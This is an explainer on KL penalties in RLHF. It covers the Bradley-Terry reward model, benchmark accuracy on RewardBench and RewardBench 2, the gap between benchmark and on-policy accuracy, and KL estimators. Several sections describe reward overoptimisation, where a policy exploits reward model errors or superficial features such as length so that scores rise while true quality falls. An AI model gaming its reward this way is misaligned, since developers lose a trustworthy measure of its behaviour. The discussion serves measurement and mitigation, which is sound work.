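# KL penalties in RLHF and whether reward benchmark accuracy still applies to the policy being trained

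## What a KL penalty constrains and what a reward benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A training run can produce millions of responses, far more than people can read, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and heavy training on its score tends to produce responses that it scores too highly. Most RLHF runs therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a frozen earlier version of itself. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

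Developers often choose the reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses in which the better ones are labeled. The language model's responses change as it trains, so developers who keep relying on that accuracy need a reason to think it still applies, and the KL penalty is the obvious candidate.

### From human comparisons to a penalised objective

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and its procedure became the standard one. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate examples, in this case summaries that the posters wrote themselves. Human labellers then pick the better of two summaries of the same post. These preference pairs train the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$.

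To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the labelled pairs. The loss for a single pair is 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score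 changes none of them and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model in training is now the policy, $\pi$, which for each prompt is a probability distribution over responses. The frozen model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which reinforcement learning starts. Training looks for the policy that maximises

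$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of moving away. The textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has this form.

### KL divergence, with two responses

The KL divergence, $K$ for short, is the average over the policy's own responses of a log ratio:

$$K=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

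The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the trained policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, then $K = 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529-0.161 = 0.368$ nats. A policy that always gave A would have a $K$ of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum in this example.

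$K$ is an average over the policy's responses, not the reference policy's, so it rises much less when the policy stops giving a common response than when it always gives a very rare one. Dropping B, which the reference policy produced half the time, raised $K$ to only 0.693 nats. A policy that always gave a response the reference policy produces once in a million tries would have a $K$ of 13.8 nats.

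Real responses consist of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Implementations usually apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score once, at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. A value of $K$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages of fiction by 24 tokens, and aimed for a $K$ of 10 nats when the continuation had to be cheerful and 6 when it had to be descriptive. That is about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, 10 nats would be 0.02 per token. From here on, values of $K$ are in nats per whole response unless stated otherwise.

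The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues give up to a constant:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under the best policy, $\pi^*$, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by an exponential in the score and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is best because the objective for a given prompt can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

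Suppose that A scores 1 point more than B in the example above. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives A 73% of the time and $K$ is 0.11 nats. With $\beta=0.5$, it gives A 88% of the time and $K$ is 0.33. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives B only about once in 22,000 tries, and $K$ is almost at its maximum of 0.69.

This calculation does not depend on whether A is the better response. If the reward model ranks the pair incorrectly, the policy moves towards the worse response by the same amount and at the same $K$. The reward model's scores determine which response the policy moves towards, and the penalty limits how far it moves.

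In practice, training only approaches $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies were still well short of it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of $K$. So $\beta$ influences $K$ but doesn't determine it. A run's KL budget is the $K$ that it may reach, or does reach.

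### What benchmark accuracy counts

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. Some items pair correct code with a buggy version. If the correct code scores 2.3 and the buggy code 1.9, the item is a win. Accuracy is the share of wins, and a model that scored at random would get 50%.

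In most of its successor, *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), each item has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. If the right response again scores 2.3 and the wrong ones score 1.9, 0.4 and 2.6, the model fails the item, even though it scored the right response above two of the wrong ones. Random scoring gets 25% of these items right, compared with 50% in the older format, so an accuracy of 70% is 45 percentage points above chance in the newer format and 20 above chance in the older one.

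This kind of accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a win by 0.4 points counts the same as a win by 13. But the policy trains on the scores themselves. Doubling every score a reward model gives leaves its benchmark accuracy unchanged, but has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Two reward models that agree on every ranking, and so have equal accuracy, can therefore produce very different policies.

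A reward model's accuracy depends on the comparisons used to measure it. On the *RewardBench* leaderboard, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 got 99.4% on the ordinary chat section and 65.1% on the section with trick questions and subtly different answers. Lambert and colleagues also note that accuracy on older preference test sets has a ceiling of about 60 to 70%, because the human annotators disagree with each other. A benchmark figure is an average over the benchmark's own prompts and responses, so the same reward model can get a different figure on a different collection.

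On-policy accuracy is the same share computed on pairs that the current policy has just produced. It is the quantity that matters to a run in progress. Measuring it requires a new source of correct labels, because nobody has labelled those pairs yet.

### The failure that the penalty guards against

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different $\beta$, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

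Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the effect its usual name, overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured it cheaply by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, as the standard of truth. This "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then judged the policies trained against those smaller models. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score from the reward model a policy is trained against keeps rising while true quality, or the gold score that represents it, stalls or falls.

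The penalty was used in language model training before anyone had measured this carefully. Ziegler and colleagues, who credit earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, subtracted $\beta$ times the log ratio from the reward. They meant the term to keep the policy's output varied and to hold the policy to responses that the reward model could still score reliably. In the fiction tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers were not asked to judge. A year later Stiennon and colleagues gave two of the same reasons, keeping the output varied and keeping it close to what the reward model had seen in training.

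Later papers make the point more strongly. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues write in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that holding the policy near its starting point "ensures that the samples scored by the RM are in-distribution for this model". (Their objective weights the reward by $1-\beta$, so their $\beta$ of 0.5 corresponds to 1 in the formula above.) Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama write in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy "in a region where the RM is accurate".

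All of these statements concern the responses that trained the reward model. None of them concerns a benchmark.

### Two links, and a penalty on one of them

Three sets of responses are easy to confuse. The training responses are the ones the reward model learned from. Ackermann and colleagues took all of theirs from the SFT model, while Stiennon and colleagues mixed samples from the current and initial policies with human-written summaries and other baselines. The benchmark responses are the ones the benchmark's builders collected, often from many different language models, without a particular training run in mind. The policy's responses are the ones the model produces at the current step of training, and they change as training continues.

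Ackermann and colleagues' argument is most plausible in their own setting, where the reward model was trained on samples from the SFT model, which is also the first reference policy. At $K=0$ the policy's responses come from the same distribution as the training responses, so the reward model is as accurate on them as on any fresh samples from that distribution. Being in-distribution guarantees no more than this accuracy, so if the reward model was right about 70% of such pairs, the penalty helps preserve 70% accuracy.

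A developer who downloads a reward model because of its benchmark score is in a weaker position. The training responses may have come from other people's models, and so may the benchmark's. For the benchmark figure to describe the current policy, accuracy must carry over from the benchmark's responses to those of the reference policy, and again from the reference policy's responses to those of the current policy. As an identity:

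$$\text{Acc}_{\text{bench}}-\text{Acc}_{\pi}=\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{bench}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}\big)+\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}-\text{Acc}_{\pi}\big)$$

The first bracket reflects the starting gap, which is the difference between the benchmark's responses and the reference policy's before any training. Any difference in prompts or labelling standards would also show up there. The second bracket reflects drift, which is the change in the policy's responses during training.

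The KL penalty only limits how far the policy drifts from the reference policy. Its formula uses only the two policies' probabilities, so replacing the benchmark with another would not change training. Suppose a reward model scores 90% on a pairwise benchmark, 72% on pairs from the reference policy and 68% on pairs from the policy after training. Of the 22-point drop, 18 points were already there before the first update. Even a $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy from moving at all would prevent only the other 4.

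The KL penalty helps with drift, but indirectly. It limits the distance between the trained policy's distribution and the reference policy's, which preserves the reward model's accuracy only if a small distance implies a small loss of accuracy. Mathematical bounds can show how far this holds in the worst case.

A good first step in judging a particular run is to compare the benchmark with the reference policy, because this requires no reinforcement learning and can be enough to rule out the benchmark figure. The next is to calculate how far accuracy can fall for a given $K$. This worst case doesn't show which errors the policy will actually encounter, so it helps to look for reward model errors the policy can reach at small $K$ before setting the strength of the penalty. Once training is under way, on-policy accuracy can be measured directly by sampling the policy's responses. If it has fallen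 well below the benchmark figure, the remaining step is to decide what to change.

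## Checking whether the benchmark resembles the reference policy before training

The starting gap exists at the beginning of training, when $K$ is zero. It can come from the benchmark's prompts and its responses, and a developer can check both before training.

### What K = 0 leaves open

Written out in full, $K$ is an average over prompts as well as responses:

$$K=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

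Here $D$ is the run's set of prompts, and the formula compares two models' responses to each prompt. Suppose a developer chooses a reward model using a benchmark of general chat, then trains on questions about tax law. At the first step, $K$ is zero on the tax questions, as it would be on any prompts, but the reward model may be poor at judging answers about tax. Keeping $K$ small does not remove this prompt shift.

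*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses both lower a reward model's accuracy, and that unfamiliar responses lower it more. "Unfamiliar" here means unlike the reward model's training data, which may not resemble the benchmark either. Before RLHF begins, the reward model can therefore be more or less accurate on the reference policy's responses than on the benchmark. It may be more accurate on them if it was trained on the reference policy's own samples.

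RewardBench 2 shows how much a benchmark's responses can differ from those of any one policy. Malik and colleagues gathered 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased queries from real chatbot users. Some of the responses are human-written, and the rest come from 20 models, ranging from Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with half a billion parameters, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer's reference policy is at most one of those 20 models.

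Some of the wrong responses were also made wrong on purpose. For just over half of the factuality material, a hidden instruction told the model to insert subtle errors. In the section on staying on topic, the rejected responses answer a version of the prompt that a language model had slightly rewritten. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected response discusses the effects on post-war international relations. When Malik and colleagues compared versions of the factuality section, reward models were worse at catching natural errors than induced ones. A reference policy in an ordinary run makes only natural errors, so a score that mixes the two kinds probably overstates how well the reward model would catch that policy's errors.

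The headline score also hides prompt shift, because it is an unweighted average of six sections. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper, averages 84.1%, but it gets 66.3% on precise instructions (such as "answer without the letter u") and 98.4% on staying on topic. If a run's prompts were 80% precise instructions and 20% factual questions, on which the model gets 84.6%, the weighted score would be 70.0%. This 14-point drop comes from the prompt mix alone, without considering the reference policy's responses.

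### Benchmark scores and training results

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is, and found that this depended on how the reward model was used. They started with best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one to keep. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering maths, code, factual recall and instruction following. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on these tests.

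That figure comes from a generator they chose because it was weak. They also tried stronger instruction-tuned models, but these got so many of their 16 responses right that choosing among them was a poor test of the reward model. The correlation may not hold for a reference policy that is already good at its task. Best-of-16 is also a mild form of optimisation, with a $K$ of at most about 1.8 nats.

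They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at $\beta=0.05$. They scored each resulting policy on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1. Four of the 17 runs show the pattern:

| Reward model's base | Its training data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork pairs | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
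| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu pairs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork pairs | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork pairs | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The reward models in the top two rows differ by 18 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO differ by only 0.2. All nine reward models that matched the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark was informative below that range, where a reward model that scored 6.1, well under chance, lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

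Mismatches mattered far more. All three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were among the best on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored between 54.5 and 56.4, little better than no training. This happened even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model come from the same pretrained base. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with $\beta$ at 0.0325. Two reward models that had the right base but were trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

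Malik and colleagues attribute the Skywork result to the change of prompts, but leaving out the Tulu pairs also removed the policy's own responses, those from Tulu 3 8B SFT, from the reward model's training data. Training on those responses is clearly not sufficient, because the Llama-based reward models were trained on them and did even worse.

These runs do not measure what happens when responses drift. The paper calls the mismatched reward models "off-policy", but it uses the term to refer to a reward model's base or its training prompts. All 17 runs began from the same policy with the same $\beta$, but this does not give them the same $K$, and nobody measured the reward models' accuracy on responses from successive stages of training. Each reported score also comes from the best checkpoint found, so any deterioration after that checkpoint would not show in the score.

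The starting gap doesn't fully explain the Llama failures either. Those reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses from the model that PPO started from, though on different prompts. The problem therefore probably arose during training. One possible cause is drift. Another is that the Llama-based reward models may have given more spread-out scores, which would have made the same $\beta$ a weaker penalty for them.

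### Varied responses predict better than one model's

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 benchmark designs on the same maths problems to find out which responses a benchmark should contain. Keeping the problems fixed removed prompt shift, and using maths provided an undisputed true reward, which is whether the final answer is correct.

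For each of 14 reward models they first measured how much of the available improvement it could deliver. They sampled 1,024 responses per problem from a policy and let the reward model pick the best of $n$, for increasing $n$, up to a $K$ of about 5.9 nats. They then fitted a curve of the form $d(a-bd)$, where $d=\sqrt{K}$ and $a$ and $b$ are constants, to the true reward of the chosen responses. Call this curve $g$, and call $f$ the corresponding curve when the true reward does the picking. Their measure is the area between the curves as a fraction of the area under $f$:

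$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^{k}|f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^{k}f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

where $k$ is the largest distance reached. A reward model that picks as well as the truth has a $\gamma$ of 0, and one that does no better than picking at random has a $\gamma$ of 1. Kim and colleagues call this the degree of overoptimisation, although it is really a shortfall. A reward model can have a high $\gamma$ because true quality barely rises, without its ever falling.

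With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a model specialised in maths, as the policy, the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a $\gamma$ of 0.457. Picking the best of 64 responses with it solved 52.8% of the problems, and PPO with it produced a policy that solved 30.2%. The much smaller oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b had a $\gamma$ of 0.994, and the corresponding figures were 26.2% and 26.0%. Across reward models, $\gamma$ tracked the results of PPO with an $r^2$ above 0.7. ($r^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.) But $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so it would be useful to have a cheap benchmark that predicts it. Seven of the designs did so to very different degrees:

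| Right answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One human-written solution | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 |
| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.179 |
| The same rewritten solution | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.497 |
| The same rewritten solution | One from Qwen1.5 7B | 0.683 |
| The same rewritten solution | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
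| The same rewritten solution | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.936 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.943 |

These values are for the MetaMATH-Mistral policy. The true reward is correctness, and an item counts as a win only if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The original RewardBench used the design in the top row for maths, and scores on it predicted almost nothing. Human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, whereas machine-generated ones average 407, so a reward model can separate the two without checking the mathematics. The small oasst model scored 95.1% on these pairs, but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in its own style. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was far more useful, went from 66.4% to 65.2% with the same change.

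The lower rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that a benchmark should resemble the reference policy. In the main table and a follow-up, Kim and colleagues tried four models, each time taking all the wrong answers from just one, and $r^2$ ranged from 0.497 to 0.752. Taking the wrong answers from a mixture of models did better than any of the four. They conclude that a benchmark should use many sources, because reward models have to score many kinds of response.

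However, neither policy in the experiment was among the models that wrote the benchmark responses. The experiment therefore compared responses from one unrelated model with responses from many, and never tested the policy's own responses. A reward model may happen to judge a single model's responses more or less accurately because of that model's tendencies, but these differences tend to average out across many models.

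A benchmark can rank reward models well without showing how accurate each one is. Subtracting 20 points from every benchmark score, for example, would leave $r^2$ unchanged. Under the best design in the table, the 14 reward models scored between 8.1% and 39.4%, because a model had to score all three right answers above all three wrong ones, which is hard. When Kim and colleagues counted each of the nine right-wrong pairs separately, on the same responses, the scores ran from 56.4% to 79.7%. Neither range estimates how often a reward model would be right about two responses from the reference policy. A varied benchmark is therefore a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but finding out how accurate the chosen reward model will be still requires the reference policy's own responses.

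Even the ranking is only partly reliable, because the designs that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83.

Two experiments on training data suggest that the source of the responses matters to a particular run. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language models as judges on responses from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, or from one of two other models. Every judge improved on validation data from its own source, but the judges trained on other models' responses did not improve the final results, and a developer could not have detected this from the validation curves alone.

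*Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets. Training against the first reward model gave the policy a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the second. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. According to the paper, the added pairs may have taught the reward model to favor superficial features that raise scores from an automated judge.

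### Matching the prompts is not enough

Evidence on matched prompts is weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that respects a particular user's stated interests with one that ignores them, and tests policies on the same queries. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the final PPO results, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two older personalised benchmarks. But it ranked only six reward models, and the correlation between two random rankings of six items has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The policy also had only half a billion parameters. The result is consistent with the case for matching prompts but adds little support.

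Even when the prompts match, a reward model's accuracy can leave much of the policy's improvement unexplained. In a larger experiment, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured the reward models' accuracy on examples from the same training set. They used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between accuracy and the improvement in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

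They also tried to correct for the starting gap by giving more weight to examples whose responses the policy was likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help. Another adjustment, which doesn't count a mistake when every worse response scores below the policy's current average, usually helped, but it didn't raise the correlation above 0.4 either. This is a reason to treat any comparison of benchmark and policy responses as a screening test, which can reveal a mismatch but doesn't convert a benchmark score into an accuracy for the run.

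### Comparing the two sets of responses

The easiest check is to have the reference policy answer the benchmark's prompts, at the temperature the training run will use, and compare its responses with the benchmark's. This requires no labels. Because both sets answer the same prompts, any difference comes from the responses.

Start with the log-likelihood per token, which is the average log probability that the reference policy gives to each token of a response:

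$$\ell(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Shang and colleagues used the exponential of this quantity for their weights, since without the division long responses would count for almost nothing. Suppose the policy's own samples average $-0.5$ and the benchmark's responses average $-1.2$. The policy then gives a typical token of its own a probability of about 0.61 and a typical benchmark token about 0.30, so the benchmark contains text that it would rarely write.

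Benchmark responses also differ from the policy's own samples if their average probability per token is higher. Bland, repetitive text can have this property even though the policy rarely produces it. Separate averages for the better and worse responses also help. If only the worse ones look unlike the policy's samples, the benchmark is testing whether the reward model can spot errors that the policy seldom makes.

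These averages are not a KL divergence between the benchmark and the reference policy. Computing one would require the probability of each response under the process that produced it, and nobody has those probabilities for responses collected from 20 models and some human writers.

Length is worth checking separately because it affected the maths pairs. The check compares the distribution of lengths in the two sets, then measures how often the longer response is the better one in the benchmark. If always picking the longer (or the shorter) response gets 75% of the pairs right, a reward model's 80% isn't impressive, and that accuracy may not carry over to a policy whose good and bad answers are equally long.

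Benchmark and reference responses can match in likelihood and length but still differ in layout, tone or the kinds of mistake they contain. A small classifier can detect some of these differences when trained to tell the two sets apart on half the prompts and tested on the other half. With equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no usable difference. Accuracy of 95% means that the sets are easy to tell apart, but the reason may be trivial, such as a habit of using bullet points. Removing the formatting and retraining the classifier shows how much of the difference was layout.

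The same method can compare the benchmark's prompts with those used in the training run. Finding no difference is weaker evidence of a match for prompts than for responses, because *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* found unfamiliar prompts harder to detect. It also helps to read a hundred prompts from each set and to replace the headline score with a weighted average of the scores on the relevant sections.

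### Labelling pairs from the reference policy

Measuring accuracy requires labels. A team can draw prompts from the run's training set, sample two responses to each from the reference policy, and have people, an automatic checker or a stronger model decide which is better. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs is $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$, and the difference between this and the benchmark score is the starting gap. Detecting a smaller gap requires more labelled pairs.

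The two figures have to use the same format, so a RewardBench 2 score can't be compared directly with a pairwise accuracy. Anyone with the reward model can rescore the benchmark by comparing each right answer with each wrong one separately. This can change the score a lot. On identical responses, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 got 20.2% in Kim and colleagues' strictest format and 72.5% when they counted pairs.

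Accuracy should drop somewhat even if the reward model handles the policy's style well. Two samples from one model are usually closer in quality than a strong model's answer and a weak model's, and close pairs are harder to judge. If the policy solves 90% of a set of problems, both answers are right or both are wrong in about 82% of pairs, and any preference between them depends on smaller differences.

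Close pairs are also harder for labellers. If the reward model is right with probability $a$, the labeller is right with probability $c$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $ac+(1-a)(1-c)$. For example, if the reward model is right 80% of the time and the labeller 75% of the time, they agree on only 65% of pairs.

Malik and colleagues found less of this effect than one might expect. They saw no clear difference in difficulty between factuality items whose four responses all came from one model and items whose responses came from several. But each item was built to have one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, and this kind of filtering discards the near-ties that make up much of an unfiltered sample.

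A control group helps separate the effect of harder pairs from the effect of an unfamiliar model. It consists of pairs sampled on the run's prompts from one of the models that supplied the benchmark's responses, labelled in the same way as the reference policy's pairs. If the reward model gets 88% on the benchmark's pairs, 74% on the control pairs and 71% on the reference policy's pairs, then 14 points of the 17-point drop come from the closer pairs, the new prompts and the labelling, and 3 come from the change of model. The control is most informative when the two models are about equally good at the task, since otherwise their pairs may differ in difficulty.

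Low accuracy on close pairs still matters, even if their closeness explains it. Many reinforcement learning methods score several responses to the same prompt and push the policy towards the better-scoring ones, so training relies on comparisons between close responses from a single model. In this example, any loss of accuracy through drift would start from 71%, not 88%.

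## Calculating how much accuracy a given KL divergence can cost

There is a mathematical limit on how far drift can lower the reward model's accuracy, and it depends only on $K$ and the model's accuracy on the reference policy's own pairs. The limit is strict when $K$ is a few hundredths of a nat, but it allows almost any drop in accuracy at the values of $K$ that many training runs reach.

### Measuring K

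Computing $K$ exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. It adds up the token log ratios for each response sampled from the policy, then averages these sums over many responses. Training logs often show an average per token instead. For 500-token responses, an average of 0.01 nats per token gives a $K$ of 5 nats.

This conversion works only if the code averages the log ratio over all tokens pooled together. Suppose half the responses each have 100 tokens and a total log ratio of 5, and the other half each have 900 tokens and a total of 4.5. $K$ is then 4.75 nats. The pooled average is 0.0095 per token, and multiplying it by the mean length of 500 gives 4.75. But if the code first averages within each response, it gets 0.05 and 0.005. Their mean is 0.0275, which multiplied by 500 gives 13.75.

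The plain log ratio is only one of three estimators in common use, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called k1, k2 and k3. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the inverse of the density ratio, they are:

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=(\rho-1)-\log\rho$$

The average of k1 is exactly $K$, but many individual values are negative, although $K$ itself never is. The squared version, k2, is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds $\rho-1$ to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so it introduces no bias, and it tends to cancel k1's noise. Schulman compared the three on pairs of normal distributions, with these results as multiples of the true KL:

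| True KL | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 |
| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.7 |

To get a standard error of 10% at the smaller divergence, k1 needs 40,000 samples and k3 needs about 200. At the larger divergence, k1 needs 400 and k3 needs 290. More samples do not remove the bias of k2, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that k2 therefore does worse than the other two when there are many samples.

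k3 can be much noisier than k1 when two language models are far apart, although Schulman concluded that it looked strictly better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and compared it with the model they started from. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave $6.76\pm0.16$ nats and k3, applied to whole responses, gave $6.28\pm2.54$. k3 is noisy here because $\rho$ is very large for a negative review that the old model often wrote and the new one almost never does. Most batches contain no such review, and one that does can give an estimate that is far too high. For some prompts the variance of k3 may have no upper limit.

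Amini and colleagues' own estimator did better than both, at $6.76\pm0.11$. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results. This uses probabilities that the models have already calculated, so it needs no extra model calls. (The technique is called Rao-Blackwellisation.)

All of these estimators assume samples come from the policy whose probabilities appear in the formula. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 no longer estimates either KL divergence if the samples come from anywhere else. So responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7 but scored at 1, or left over from an earlier version of the policy, give the wrong KL estimate unless the code corrects for the difference.

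Clipping can also distort the estimate of $K$. Some implementations clip each log ratio at a threshold $\tau$ to stop rare responses from destabilising training. With $\tau=10$, a log ratio of 40 counts as 10. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the trade-off between this error and the noise that clipping removes. Its rule for choosing $\tau$ would clip about 14% of responses in a batch of 1,000 prompts with four responses each, at 95% confidence. Such a threshold may suit training, but the $K$ used to judge accuracy should come from unclipped log ratios.

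### Which KL, and whether the penalty limits it

KL divergence is not symmetric. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's responses. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes it as punishing the policy for putting probability where the reference would not. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses and grows when the policy makes those responses much less likely. If the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce, the forward KL is infinite, even if the reverse KL is small.

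A training run can report $K$ correctly even though its penalty fails to limit $K$. The penalty changes the policy only through its gradient, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) showed that an unbiased estimate of $K$ can have a biased gradient, depending on whether the estimate is placed in the reward or the loss. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding k1 to the loss and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. Some of the paper's runs with k1 in the loss became unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward led to collapse.

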